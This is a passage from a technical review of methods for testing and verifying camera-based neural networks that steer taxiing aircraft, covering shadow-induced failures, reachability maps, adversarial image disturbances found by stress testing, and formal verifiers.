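The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the aircraft's own shadow, which the team saw moving across the images, because X-Plane's setting turns off every shadow in the scene. The test also used a single starting position, so the size of the effect from other positions is unknown. Nor does it show how the shadow affects the network's output. The dark edge might look like a marking, or the shadow might make the real line harder to detect. Placing an artificial shadow at different positions on noon images would help to answer that, and would show whether a shadow alone is enough to cause the failure.

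Tracking depends on where the shadow falls, so a test at a single time in the afternoon could miss the problem if the shadow happened to be in a harmless position.

### Finding the cause automatically

Torfah and colleagues later found the same pattern without plotting it by hand. They trained a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions, to predict when a taxiing network would fail, using the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The tree raised most of its alerts between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons.

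However, the tree could not identify the shadow because its data had no entry for shadows. It could only link failures to clear afternoons. Both teams identified the shadow by looking at what happened in the simulations.

Newer methods for diagnosing failures have the same limitation. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, treat an input as a cause if changing it would have avoided the failure, and they also measure how large the change must be. Earlier work recorded only whether an input had changed. For a taxiing run that failed at 2 pm, the new measure could distinguish between a failure avoided by starting ten minutes earlier and one avoided only by starting four hours earlier. They tested the method on self-driving cars in two simulators, not on taxiing. Applied to Fremont and colleagues' table, it could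 identify the time and the cloud type as causes, but it could identify the shadow only if shadow rendering were one of the inputs.

### A network that the shadow did not affect

The shadow problem doesn't appear in every taxiing network. Chakraborty and colleagues studied a different one in the morning, in the evening and at night. In the evening the camera could see the aircraft's shadow, but the starting positions from which the aircraft left the runway were similar to those in the morning. Clear and overcast mornings also gave similar results. (Night was more complicated, because poor visibility helped from some starting positions and hurt from others.)

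The paper attributes the cloud result to the system averaging neighboring pixels before the network processes the image. This reduces differences in color and keeps larger features such as lane markings. The paper doesn't apply this explanation to the shadow, where it would probably be weaker, since an aircraft's shadow is also large.

The two studies may not disagree, because Chakraborty and colleagues count a failure only if the aircraft gets 10 m from the line within 10 seconds. A shadow that pulled it 3 m to the side would break Boeing's requirement but not count as a failure in their study. Their network may handle shadows better, but finding out would require testing it against the 1.5 m limit.

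### Replacing the network's estimates with the true values

Changing one thing and rerunning a failed case can also show which part of the system is at fault. When Fremont and colleagues reran the failed cases with the true CTE and HE in place of the network's estimates, the controller met the requirement every time, even from starting positions near the intersection. The failures therefore came from the network's estimates.

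If some runs had still failed, the controller or the starting conditions would have been at fault, and improving the network would not have fixed those failures. This check is worth doing early, before investigating shadows and lighting.

The test shows that perfect estimates are enough to prevent these failures, but imperfect ones might be enough too. A controller that ignored sudden jumps in the estimates might also have prevented some of the failures, even with the same network.

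A natural next step would be to replace only one of the two estimates. This could show whether CTE or HE is the bigger problem, but the results would need careful interpretation because the controller adds the two together. In the earlier example, a 1 m CTE bias and a 1 degree HE bias in the same direction together just break Boeing's limit. Correcting the CTE reduces the offset to 0.59 m, and correcting the HE instead reduces it to 1 m. The run passes either way, so neither error causes the failure on its own.

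Correcting only one estimate can make things worse. A 2 m bias in CTE and a 3 degree bias in HE nearly cancel when they act in opposite directions. If the controller receives the true CTE but still receives the biased HE, the aircraft settles about 1.8 m from the centerline and fails. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the network's CTE estimates were good and the true values were bad.

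### Were these conditions missing from the training images?

A simpler explanation for all these failures is that the network was trained on few or no examples of the conditions. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley team at first which training images it had used, so they couldn't check. Torfah and colleagues suspected a similar gap when the shadow caused errors in their network.

This explanation is compatible with the shadow experiment. The shadow sets off the error during a run, and a lack of shadows in the training images could explain why the network never learned to ignore them. Switching off shadow rendering tests only the first claim. To test the second, a team would have to train two copies of the network on image sets that differ only in whether they include shadows.

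Asaadi and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Their industrial partner trained the same type of network on images taken at different times and in different weather. They then tested whether, under conditions absent from its training data, the network's estimate put the aircraft on the correct side of the 2 m limit.

| Training images | Test condition | Correct when the aircraft was within 2 m | Correct when it was more than 2 m away |
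|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 95% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 83% | 87% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% | 85% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 1% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 20% |

The network in the last two rows almost always estimated that the aircraft was close to the line, even when it wasn't. At 12:15 pm under overcast skies, it missed 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 m away. This is consistent with a gap in its training data, since all its training images were taken in clear weather.

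The other rows fit it less well. The network trained only on afternoon images did reasonably well at 7:30 am, a time absent from its training data. The one trained on clear mornings and afternoons did badly at 11:45 on a clear morning, probably within half an hour of images in its training set. The hours and weather in the training data would not have predicted either result. The comparison is rough because the two networks were tested under different conditions and Asaadi and colleagues didn't have the training images themselves.

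A gap in the training data remains a likely reason for the failures of Boeing's network that depend on light and cloud. Those failures disappeared when Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on images from all hours and weather, but the trouble at the intersection persisted and may be a different kind of problem. If the markings are hidden, a network can estimate its position only from something else in the picture, such as the edge of the pavement, so more training images will help only if the picture contains such a clue.

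## Mapping every starting position that ends off the runway

Random search can easily miss a failure that happens only from a particular spot and heading. To avoid this, Chakraborty and Bansal mapped which combinations of starting position and heading on a stretch of runway lead an aircraft off the pavement.

The backward reachable tube (BRT) is the set of starting states from which the aircraft ends up off the runway within a given time. The calculation begins with the states that are already off the runway and works backward to the states that lead there. Chakraborty and Bansal's project page shows two aircraft that start at the same spot with different headings. The aircraft that starts inside the BRT runs off the side, while the one that starts outside it tracks the line.

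### The smallest margin on each path

A state here consists of the cross-track error, the heading error and the distance along the runway. The distance matters because the pavement looks different from one place to the next.

At any state x, the margin l(x) = 10 − |CTE| is the aircraft's distance from the edge of the runway, and it turns negative once the aircraft has left. The value function V gives the smallest margin on the whole path that starts at x and lasts until time T:

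V(x) = minimum of l(state at time t), for t from 0 to T

The BRT is the set of all states where V(x) is zero or less. V(x) is the robustness value of the strict requirement, calculated for every starting state instead of for one run. The limit is 10 m rather than 1.5 m.

The aircraft in the earlier example starts 9 m from the line and points 10 degrees outward. With correct estimates, it gets no farther than about 9.4 m from the line, so V is 0.6 and the start is outside the BRT. If the network outputs zero for both values on the first image, the aircraft reaches about 10.2 m, so V is −0.2 and the same start is inside the BRT.

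V can be computed by working backward from the final time T. Simulating a run from every state would also give V, but the simulator would repeatedly render almost the same pictures, because neighboring runs pass through almost the same states. At time T there is no path left, so V equals the margin. One moment earlier, the steering command takes the aircraft from x to a nearby state whose V is already known, and V(x) is the smaller of that value and the margin at x. Repeating this step back to time zero gives V for every start. The method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability because its continuous-time version is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

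(Anyone who reimplements the method should take the equations of motion from the 2024 follow-up by Chakraborty and colleagues. The 2022 paper prints the sine and cosine the wrong way round, which would make an aircraft that is parallel to the line slide sideways at 5 m/s.)

### A million pictures and two maps

The backward calculation needs the steering command at every state, and no formula gives that for a camera and a neural network. Chakraborty and Bansal got the commands from the simulator:

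1. They laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states over 150 m of runway. It runs from 11 m left of the line to 11 m right of it, from 100 to 250 m along the runway, and up to 28 degrees of heading error to either side.
2. X-Plane rendered the camera's picture at each grid state. The network estimated CTE and HE from it, and the controller turned the estimates into a steering command, which they recorded.
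3. A standard solver used these commands to compute the BRT.
4. They computed a second BRT for a system with perfect perception, in which the controller receives the true CTE and HE.
5. They compared the two maps, simulated runs from starts that fail only with the real network, and looked at the pictures along the way.

The grid has 1,030,301 states, spaced 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading.

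The fourth step has the same purpose as Fremont and colleagues' reruns with the true values, but it covers the whole map at once. Some starts fail even with perfect perception. Under the control law, an aircraft that points 28 degrees outward moves about 2.3 m further toward the edge before it is parallel to the line. If it starts closer to the edge than that, it leaves the runway however good the network is. The starts worth investigating are therefore the ones that appear only in the real system's BRT.

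The network's input may be much coarser than the 360 × 200 image that X-Plane renders. Chakraborty and Bansal refer to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) for the network's training details, and the network in that paper takes an 8 × 16 grayscale image as input. The 2024 follow-up also shows downsampled versions of the images.

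### Near the edge, and worse on the right

The real BRT was larger than the ideal one mainly near the sides of the runway, for aircraft that point away from the centerline. Chakraborty and Bansal plotted the network's error against CTE and HE at 160 m along the runway, and the error was unusually high for these starts. Pictures taken from these starts show only a small part of the runway because the camera points over the edge.

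Errors do the most damage in these states. At 28 degrees, the aircraft gets 2.3 m closer to the edge each second it doesn't turn, so one second of wrong estimates roughly doubles the room it needs.

The error plot shows that the network does badly in these states, but it doesn't prove that the narrow view is the reason. The network might also have learned from too few images of such extreme positions. Rendering the same states with a wider camera angle, and training a second network on the wider pictures, would help separate the two explanations.

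The real BRT is also asymmetric, unlike the ideal one, and is larger to the right of the centerline. The controller and the equations of motion are the same on both sides, so the difference must come from the pictures or the network. Chakraborty and Bansal attribute it to the camera's position on the right wing. They compared pictures from mirrored positions and found that the camera captures more of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centerline than when it is right of it.

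That is a good explanation, but comparing two pictures is a weak test of it because the markings at the side of the runway may also differ between left and right. A better test would be to move the virtual camera to the left wing, retrain the network on the new pictures and recompute the map. If the camera's position is the cause, the larger side of the BRT should switch too.

### A side stripe taken for the centerline

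The evidence is much better for a failure near the start of the mapped stretch. At 110 m along the runway, the BRT was unusually large for aircraft that start to the right of the centerline and point away from it. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states and examined the images from it. The network mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centerline, so the controller steered toward the stripe and the aircraft left the pavement.

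They then covered the stripe in the pictures with a patch of the runway's color and repeated the run from the same starting position. The aircraft taxied successfully, and since only the stripe had changed, the stripe caused the failure.

The published test covers one starting state, so it doesn't show how much of the enlarged region is due to the stripe. Recomputing the 110 m part of the map with the stripe covered in every picture would show that.

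Chakraborty and Bansal's network is different, but the result makes it more plausible that Fremont and colleagues' aircraft followed the crossing runway's markings at the intersection. The same patch test, with those markings covered, would check this.

### The same runway at night

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed a map for 9 pm. At 110 m, the BRT was smaller at night in the region where the stripe had caused trouble, because the stripe was too dark to mislead the network. At 190 m, the BRT was larger at night near the left edge of the runway, where the centerline was hard to make out in the images.

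| Starting state | Morning | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m along, right of the line, pointing away from it | Leaves the runway | Stays on the runway |
| The same state with the stripe covered | Stays on the runway | Not tested |
| 190 m along, near the left edge | Stays on the runway | Leaves the runway |

Morning and night pictures differ in many ways, so the first row doesn't prove that the dark stripe caused the different results. To check, Chakraborty and Bansal took the night picture from that state and changed only the small area containing the stripe. They blended it in varying proportions with the same area of the morning picture, which made the stripe brighter or darker. The error in the CTE estimate grew as the stripe got brighter.

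The blending test measures the error on a single picture, and the patch test measures what happens to the moving aircraft. Together they are convincing evidence that a well-lit stripe causes the failure. Nobody has run the equivalent test for the failure at 190 m, which would brighten only the centerline in the night pictures.

Limiting the system to daytime would prevent the failure at 190 m but not the one at 110 m. Brightening the night pictures before the network processes them might fix the 190 m failure but bring back the one at 110 m.

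### 6.5 hours, 67.5 days or 15 minutes

Computing the map and picking out the failures took about 6.5 hours, most of which went to rendering the pictures and running the network on them. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every state in the grid would have taken 67.5 days, at an average of 6 seconds per run.

The paper gives the number of starting points as about 10^5, probably a misprint for 10^6. At 6 seconds each, 10^5 runs take only about 7 days, whereas 67.5 days is enough for 972,000 runs, close to the 1.03 million states in the grid. The 2024 follow-up gives 10^6 runs and an estimate of about 70 days. On these figures, computing the map is about 250 times faster than simulating every start.

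A tester who needs only one failure doesn't have to simulate every starting position. Chakraborty and Bansal also tried a random search, which took 145 runs on average to find the stripe failure once. At 6 seconds per run, that is less than 15 minutes. This is much quicker than building the map, and a sampler that learns from earlier runs might be quicker still.

The map is more useful than a list of random runs for showing how far a failure extends. In the list, an aircraft that followed the stripe looks like any other that started near the edge and ran off. On the map, the stripe shows up as a bulge in the failure region at 110 m but not at other distances, so the tester knows where to look. Overlaying the morning and night maps also shows every starting position where the outcomes differ.

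### What the map leaves out

Each map applies to only one combination of light and weather, so mapping afternoon shadows or rain would take another 6.5 hours each. It also covers only 150 m of runway, while Fremont and colleagues started their runs anywhere along 2,000 m. Mapping 2,000 m at the same spacing would take about 3.6 days.

The solver has the steering command only at the grid states and estimates it in between, so the map could miss a failure that happens only between grid states. The BRT is therefore an approximation, and a start outside it is probably safe but not proven safe. The map also uses only one image per state, so it can't show whether a passing cloud would make an aircraft do worse from the same state.

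The biggest problem is that the work multiplies with every added variable. A fourth variable with 101 values, such as the time of day, would raise the time from 6.5 hours to about 27 days. Chakraborty and Bansal ran into this in their second case study, an indoor robot whose state has five variables. Even with a coarser grid, there were 24 million states and the work took 6.5 days.

Mapping a stricter limit, such as Boeing's requirement of 1.5 m, would take very little extra work. The pictures and steering commands don't depend on the limit, so only the solver would have to run again, using the stored commands. The grid has just 13 positions across the 3 m that Boeing's limit allows, though, so a finer one would be better.

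In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues addressed the growth problem by training a neural network to approximate V. The network takes the state, the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud condition (clear or overcast) as inputs, so it covers all six combinations of time and cloud. They used about a million sampled states instead of a full grid for each combination. The whole procedure took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 hours for a grid covering the same conditions.

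That saving is modest, but it should grow with the number of variables. The learned map reproduced the edge, camera, stripe and night failures. The researchers also used it to label images for an anomaly detector and for retraining. But each of the five runways needed a separate network, because training a single one for all of them was unstable. The calculation also looks 10 seconds ahead, and an aircraft can roll up to 50 m in that time, so aircraft that start beyond about 200 m can run past the end of the mapped stretch, where there are no images.

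### Allowing for any error up to a limit

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a newer version of the method, which replaces the images in the backward calculation with the assumption that errors in CTE and HE stay within certain bounds. At every moment, the calculation uses the most harmful errors within those bounds. These are easy to find for this controller because a larger error always changes the steering more, so the worst error is always the largest one allowed in one direction or the other.

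Lin and colleagues took the bounds from the errors that a taxiing network made on a set of X-Plane images. A coverage of 0.99, for example, means that the bounds include 99% of the observed errors. With the errors reduced to two bounds, a graphics processor computes each map in at most 2 seconds, for a grid of the same size and a 20-second horizon.

They report that an aircraft starting on the centerline and pointing along it stays on the runway up to a coverage of 0.9968. The formula for the settled offset gives an idea of how large those errors are. A constant error pushes the aircraft to the edge when

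CTE error + 0.59 · HE error ≈ 10 m,

with HE in degrees. An error of 5 m in CTE together with 8.5 degrees in HE would be about enough. The result therefore says that the aircraft stays on the pavement despite very large errors. It doesn't say that the aircraft stays anywhere near the line.

It also leaves out the 0.3% or so of errors that were larger. If these are scattered over the runway, they probably do little harm, since one bad image moves the aircraft only slightly. If they all come from one place, such as a stretch with a misleading stripe, they could occur back to back for several seconds and take the aircraft off the runway. The coverage figure is the same in both cases, so a map made from actual pictures is still needed.

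Because each map takes only seconds, Lin and colleagues could compute one for many controllers. At a coverage of 0.997, the original controller was no longer safe, but some controllers with other gains were safe. Raising the gain on HE too far makes the aircraft drift, because a wrong heading estimate outweighs a correct offset estimate. With double the HE gain, for example, each degree of constant HE bias shifts the aircraft sideways by 1.19 m instead of 0.59 m. Raising the gain on CTE too far makes the aircraft overcorrect when it misjudges its position.

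The paper also confirms that the original control law is in degrees. The paper uses radians and lists the CTE gain as −0.013, which matches 0.74 degrees (0.0129 radians) after rounding.

In a second case study with a simulated rover, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state. These missed many of the unsafe states found by the backward calculation, which assumes worst-case errors.

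### Proving starts safe with generated pictures

Other groups have worked on the opposite problem of proving that certain starts are safe. Katz and colleagues trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce the small runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing other variation in the scene. They joined the generator to the taxiing network to form a single network that maps state to steering. Existing tools can calculate the full range of steering commands this network might give within a small cell of states.

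They divided the states into such cells and, from each one, followed every cell the aircraft could reach next. If none of the paths leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go. With a BRT computed from sampled pictures, by contrast, one simulation can check a start marked as failing, but there is no proof that a start marked as safe is safe.

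Katz and colleagues could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway, but only for images their generator can produce. They trained the generator on a 200 m stretch beginning about 300 m down the runway. The stripe failure happened near 110 m, outside that stretch, so it doesn't contradict their guarantee.

Later work has made the calculation tighter and the images more realistic. Cai and colleagues calculate several control steps together, which slows the growth of the overestimate. On taxiing images, Akinwande and colleagues' 2026 model scores 0.904 for structural similarity to the simulator's pictures (1 would be identical), compared with 0.849 for Katz and colleagues' simplified generator of about the same size. The newer model's extra inputs also represent physical quantities such as lighting, so it would be clear which conditions a proof covers.

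Akinwande and colleagues' procedure classified all 10,000 cells of an emergency-braking benchmark as safe or unsafe, including the 38% that earlier work had left undecided. They proved 6,536 cells safe, more than half of them by working backward from the unsafe states. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, even though the system had only two state variables and used grayscale images.

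Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) simplify the problem in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* by generating exactly one image for each state. This gives tighter results on a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, but such a model can't represent the same spot on the runway in both morning and evening light unless the state includes the time of day.

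## Finding the smallest image change that causes a failure

The searches and maps described so far used unaltered simulator images. In 2020, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer altered the images to find how small a change could steer the aircraft off the pavement. They applied a method called adaptive stress testing to their small network. Earlier uses of the method had involved only a few variables at a time.

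### A reward for likely failures

In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls part of the environment to find conditions that make the system fail. Here the camera takes one picture a second, and the algorithm chooses a disturbance to add to each picture before the network processes it. The controller uses the network's estimate to steer, the X-Plane simulator moves the aircraft, and the camera takes the next picture. A run ends when the aircraft is more than 10 m from the centerline, which counts as a failure, or has rolled 200 m down the runway.

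The algorithm tries to collect the highest total reward over a run:

- for each disturbance: the logarithm of its likelihood
- for ending in a failure: 0
- for ending without a failure: −α − β · (distance from a failure)

Larger disturbances are treated as less likely, so they receive a larger penalty. The constants α and β are very large, so any failure scores better than any run without one. Among the failures, the most likely sequence scores best, because adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods.

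Julian and colleagues tried two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search, which took 1 to 6 hours, builds a tree of disturbance sequences from one starting position and spends most of its simulations on the branches that have scored well. Deep Q-learning, which took 24 to 36 hours, trains a second neural network to predict the total reward from each choice. The trained network works from any starting position.

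### From 128 pixels to one number

A disturbance to an 8 × 16 image consists of 128 numbers, one for each pixel. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by a fixed amount, there would be about 3 × 10^38 possible disturbances for every image, far too many for a search that learns by trial and error.

Julian and colleagues therefore let the search choose only δ, the maximum change to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The sign of δ determines which way to push the steering. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then finds the pattern of pixel changes.

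Marabou checks whether any pattern that changes no pixel by more than δ can change the rudder command by at least ε. It either returns such a pattern or proves that none exists. To find the largest possible ε, the researchers ran ten of these checks in parallel with evenly spaced values of ε. They kept the interval between the largest ε for which Marabou found a pattern and the smallest for which it proved there was none, which is about a tenth of the original interval, and repeated the process until the interval was narrower than 0.003. Under this network's control law (rudder = 0.015 · CTE + 0.008 · HE), 0.003 is equivalent to a 0.2 m error in CTE.

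The steering law is simple enough to merge into the network's last layer, so Marabou could analyze the rudder command directly. The network is also small, so these questions are quick to answer.

### A failure at 0.028

Without disturbances, this network had brought the aircraft to within 0.3 m of the centerline on average. The table shows what happened when tree search could choose between two disturbances for each picture, a full-strength push to the left or to the right:

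| Maximum pixel change δ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | No failure found |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Off the pavement after 26 pictures |
| 0.029 | Off the pavement after 24 pictures |
| 0.035 | Off the pavement after 21 pictures |
| 0.040 | Off the pavement after 11 pictures |

On the usual scale of 256 gray levels, 0.028 is about seven levels.

This is the smallest change the search found, but a smaller one may exist. Two choices for each of about 40 pictures give roughly a trillion sequences, and tree search tries only some of them. The search missed better answers when Julian and colleagues repeated it at δ = 0.035 with three, four and six disturbance strengths to choose from. Each set still included the two full-strength disturbances, so the 21-picture failure was still available, but the search returned less likely failures that took 35, 35 and 46 pictures. Julian and colleagues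 explain that the search also had to consider many weak disturbances, which seldom lead to a failure.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, made a simulated aircraft leave the runway with a maximum pixel change of 0.021. They attacked a different 8 × 16 network, the one Katz and colleagues used, and their simulation updates the image and the steering ten times a second instead of once. The two thresholds therefore don't show which network is more robust.

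### Turning right to leave on the left

Pushing the steering to the left on every image takes the aircraft off the left side at δ = 0.040 but not at δ = 0.035. As with a constant bias, the aircraft settles where the controller's correction cancels the push. Holding it 10 m from the line would take a constant error of 0.15 in the rudder command.

The search found another way to cause a failure, by first turning the aircraft to the right and then pushing it to the left, so that it swung across the centerline and off the far side. With six strengths to choose from, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth until it left the pavement. A test that applied only the constant push would have found no failure at 0.035.

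Random disturbances of the same size had much less effect. For each image, Julian and colleagues generated 5,000 random patterns, which took about as long as running Marabou, and used the one that changed the network's output most. Under these disturbances, the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centerline.

Random changes have much less effect than the worst possible change because changes to different pixels mostly cancel out. Suppose the network simply added up 128 equally important pixels, and the random changes were spread evenly between −δ and δ. The most damaging of 5,000 random patterns would then have only about a fifth of the effect of the worst possible one. Ordinary camera noise of this size is probably harmless to this network, since it is typically less damaging than the worst of 5,000 random patterns.

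### Faint edge lines and a gap in the centerline

Julian and colleagues also examined the altered images. They converted the small images back to full size by brightening or darkening the original pixels. Many full-size images shrink to the same small one, so this is only one possible version. The disturbances had darkened the lines along the edges of the pavement until they were hard to see, which suggests that the network relies on those lines.

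The disturbances also affected the steering much more at 14 and 15 seconds than before. The aircraft was then crossing the centerline in the gap between two dashes. To test whether the gap mattered, Julian and colleagues applied the same disturbance strategy from other starting points along the runway, so that the aircraft crossed the line in different places. The aircraft that crossed between dashes reached the edge of the pavement, and the others stayed on it.

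This is good evidence that this particular attack depends on the gap. It is weaker evidence that crossing at a dash is safe, because the search optimized the attack for a run that crossed at a gap. A new search from each starting point might find a different attack that works at a dash. A more direct test of the gap's role would be to fill it with white paint in the simulator and repeat the original run, much as Chakraborty and Bansal covered the misleading stripe with a patch.

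The result resembles the failure of Boeing's network at the runway intersection, where both the centerline and the edge markings were hidden. The networks are different, but in both cases the aircraft veered off course where the centerline was missing and the edge lines were faint or absent.

### How likely is the likeliest failure?

The paper's log-likelihoods match a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. For a sequence that uses the same δ throughout, this gives

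log-likelihood = −(number of pictures) · (0.92 + (δ / 0.01)² / 2)

The failure at 0.028 scores −125.8 and the one at 0.040 scores −98.1. By this measure, the failure with the largest pixel changes is the most likely in the table, because it needs only 11 images. The search looks for the most likely failure, which is therefore not necessarily the one with the smallest pixel changes.

The scores are useful for ranking failures but give little information about how often one would happen. The bell curve is assumed rather than measured from real disturbances. It also treats each picture as independent, whereas dirt on a lens would affect every picture in a row. And it gives the pattern Marabou computed the same likelihood as random noise of the same size, although the random patterns never caused a failure.

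The search also looks for only the single most likely failure, so it may miss other ways the system can fail. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) addresses this by training a generative model to produce many different failures. Its test cases include a simulated lunar lander and an F-16.

### The Venus verifier on two other Boeing networks

A verifier can also check single inputs without simulating a moving aircraft. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) does this for two Boeing networks, using a verifier called Venus. One network sorts pictures of obstacles into vehicles, people and unfamiliar objects, and the other predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle; neither tracks a centerline.

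The obstacle network has about 100,000 units and takes color images of 255 × 255 pixels as input. For each of 20 images that the network classified correctly, Venus had two hours to prove that no change up to a given size could alter the classification, or to find one that did.

| Maximum change per pixel | Proved | Refuted | No answer within two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
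| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs cover very little. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighboring gray levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the changes in the first two rows are smaller than any such an image can contain. At 0.01, or about 2.5 gray levels, Venus proved nothing and refuted half the cases. In one of the refuted cases, the network mistook a vehicle for an unfamiliar object. Even without an attack, the network has an overall error rate of about 30%, which is probably the more urgent problem.

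The collision network was much easier to check because it takes only eight numbers as input: the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of the other vehicle. Each check took less than a second. Kouvaros and colleagues used 50 situations that ended in a collision and 50 that didn't, all of which the network had predicted correctly. Venus proved that changes of up to 1.5 in every input could not turn any of the 50 safe predictions into a collision warning. It also proved that 48 of the 50 collision predictions would not change at a limit of 0.05, and 45 at a limit of 1.5. The refuted cases are dangerous because the aircraft would continue its landing without a warning.

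Some of the changed predictions may not be mistakes. If the other vehicle is slower, the collision may not happen, and the new prediction would be correct. The network was most sensitive to that vehicle's speed. Changing it by up to 1 altered 3 of the 50 collision predictions, compared with 1 for each of the other inputs.

Some of the same researchers later analyzed networks that estimate an aircraft's position and orientation during landing (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023, *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*).

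### Pixel changes or natural conditions

Fremont and colleagues think failures like these matter less than the ones they found. They call their shadow and intersection failures "meaningful counterexamples that could easily arise in the real world" and contrast them with pixel-level attacks. They also stress that theirs are failures of the whole system, not just the network. This second objection applies to the Venus study but not to the work of Julian and colleagues, whose simulated aircraft left the pavement.

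Julian and colleagues justify altering the images by pointing out that real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots. But a limit on δ describes these features poorly. A skid mark across a white line changes a few pixels a lot, whereas the attack may make small changes to every pixel. A proof that the aircraft is safe up to δ = 0.028 would not cover the skid mark, and a failure at 0.028 doesn't mean that a skid mark would cause one. Fremont and colleagues have the better argument about what might happen at an airport.

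However, a search over natural conditions can vary only what someone has thought to include. Fremont and colleagues' program varied the weather, the time and the starting position, so it couldn't have made the edge lines fainter or the gaps in the centerline longer. The pixel-level search needed no such list, and its results pointed to both changes. The obvious next step is to render a runway with worn edge lines or longer gaps and see whether the aircraft still tracks the centerline. Julian and colleagues don't report such a test, though they suggest trying large skid marks, puddles and a second camera on the left wing.

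Pixel limits also help defend against a deliberate attack on the camera feed. Rober and colleagues run a verifier on every picture while the aircraft taxis. It calculates every position and heading that the network might have estimated from the unaltered picture, and a safety filter overrides the steering if any of them could lead off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft that had left the runway under attack stayed on it, and the calculation took about 0.03 seconds per picture.

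The guarantee holds only if the network's error on unaltered pictures stays within a known limit, and a shadow or a hidden centerline could cause a larger error. Defending against pixel changes therefore still requires testing the network under natural conditions.

### Disturbances with a physical cause

Work from 2025 and 2026 has partly moved away from pixel limits. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out that turning a camera slightly can change every pixel. A pixel limit loose enough to allow for this would be too loose to prove anything useful. They instead calculate the possible images from how objects in the scene can move, and follow the effects through the closed loop. They have tested this only on three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

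In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a runway is flat, which gives an exact formula for how its image changes when the camera moves. They adapted the verifier Venus to use this formula and tested a network that detects for a pilot whether the runway is visible. Venus could prove that the network's output stays the same for only 16% of the test images when the camera shifts by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it rotates by up to 1 degree.

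These figures are low for such small movements, but the network wasn't trained for robustness, and the lack of a proof doesn't show that the network fails. The method would also need a different requirement for centerline tracking, where the estimate should change by the right amount when the camera moves. The formula covers only camera movement, so it can't describe a shadow crossing the runway.

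Two other projects limit the kinds of images they consider. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check a network that locates points on a parked airplane. Their check covers every blend of one image and several copies with local changes. A taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses Katz and colleagues' image generator, so its inputs describe the scene and include no pixels.

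Physical attacks have mostly targeted cars. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), patches on the road surface have made automated cars leave their lane, but some attacks that fooled an object detector more than 70% of the time failed to affect the car's driving. This is a good reason to test the whole control loop, as Julian and colleagues did. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a sequence of patches steered a real vehicle left and right on command, so attacks that unfold over several images can work outside simulators.

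However, results on a computer may not carry over to the real world. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the patch design that worked best on digital images was generally not the most effective outdoors.

*PASS* (2026) describes a landing simulator that can vary the light, the weather, the runway's appearance and partial obstructions while keeping the aircraft's path the same. A similar tool for taxiing could show the same approach to the centerline with clear and worn edge lines, or with and without a gap, and measure how much the network's estimate changes.

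## Describing failures in terms of image features

A search can produce thousands of failing images, but a developer deciding what to fix needs a short description of what they have in common, such as "the aircraft's shadow is in view". Fremont and colleagues found such descriptions by looking at images. Torfah and colleagues' decision tree did not include shadows.

*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for labeling image features and tries it on Boeing's TaxiNet. A person labels a few hundred images, and an algorithm learns to recognize each labeled feature from the activity of the network's neurons. The resulting rules can label thousands more images, so a developer can compare the network's errors on images with and without a given feature.

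### Reading a shadow from the neurons

The work on TaxiNet had five steps:

1. The researchers and the company's experts agreed on ten features: centerline, shadow, skid marks, position, heading, time of day, weather, visibility, intersections and objects.
2. The researchers labeled 450 test images by hand.
3. They ran half of these through TaxiNet and recorded the outputs of the 160 neurons in the three layers before the final one.
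4. For each feature, they trained a decision tree on these numbers. Each path through the tree is a rule of the form "if this neuron's output is below one value and that neuron's is above another, the image shows a shadow". They kept only rules that made no mistakes on the images they came from.
5. They checked the rules on the other half of the labeled images.

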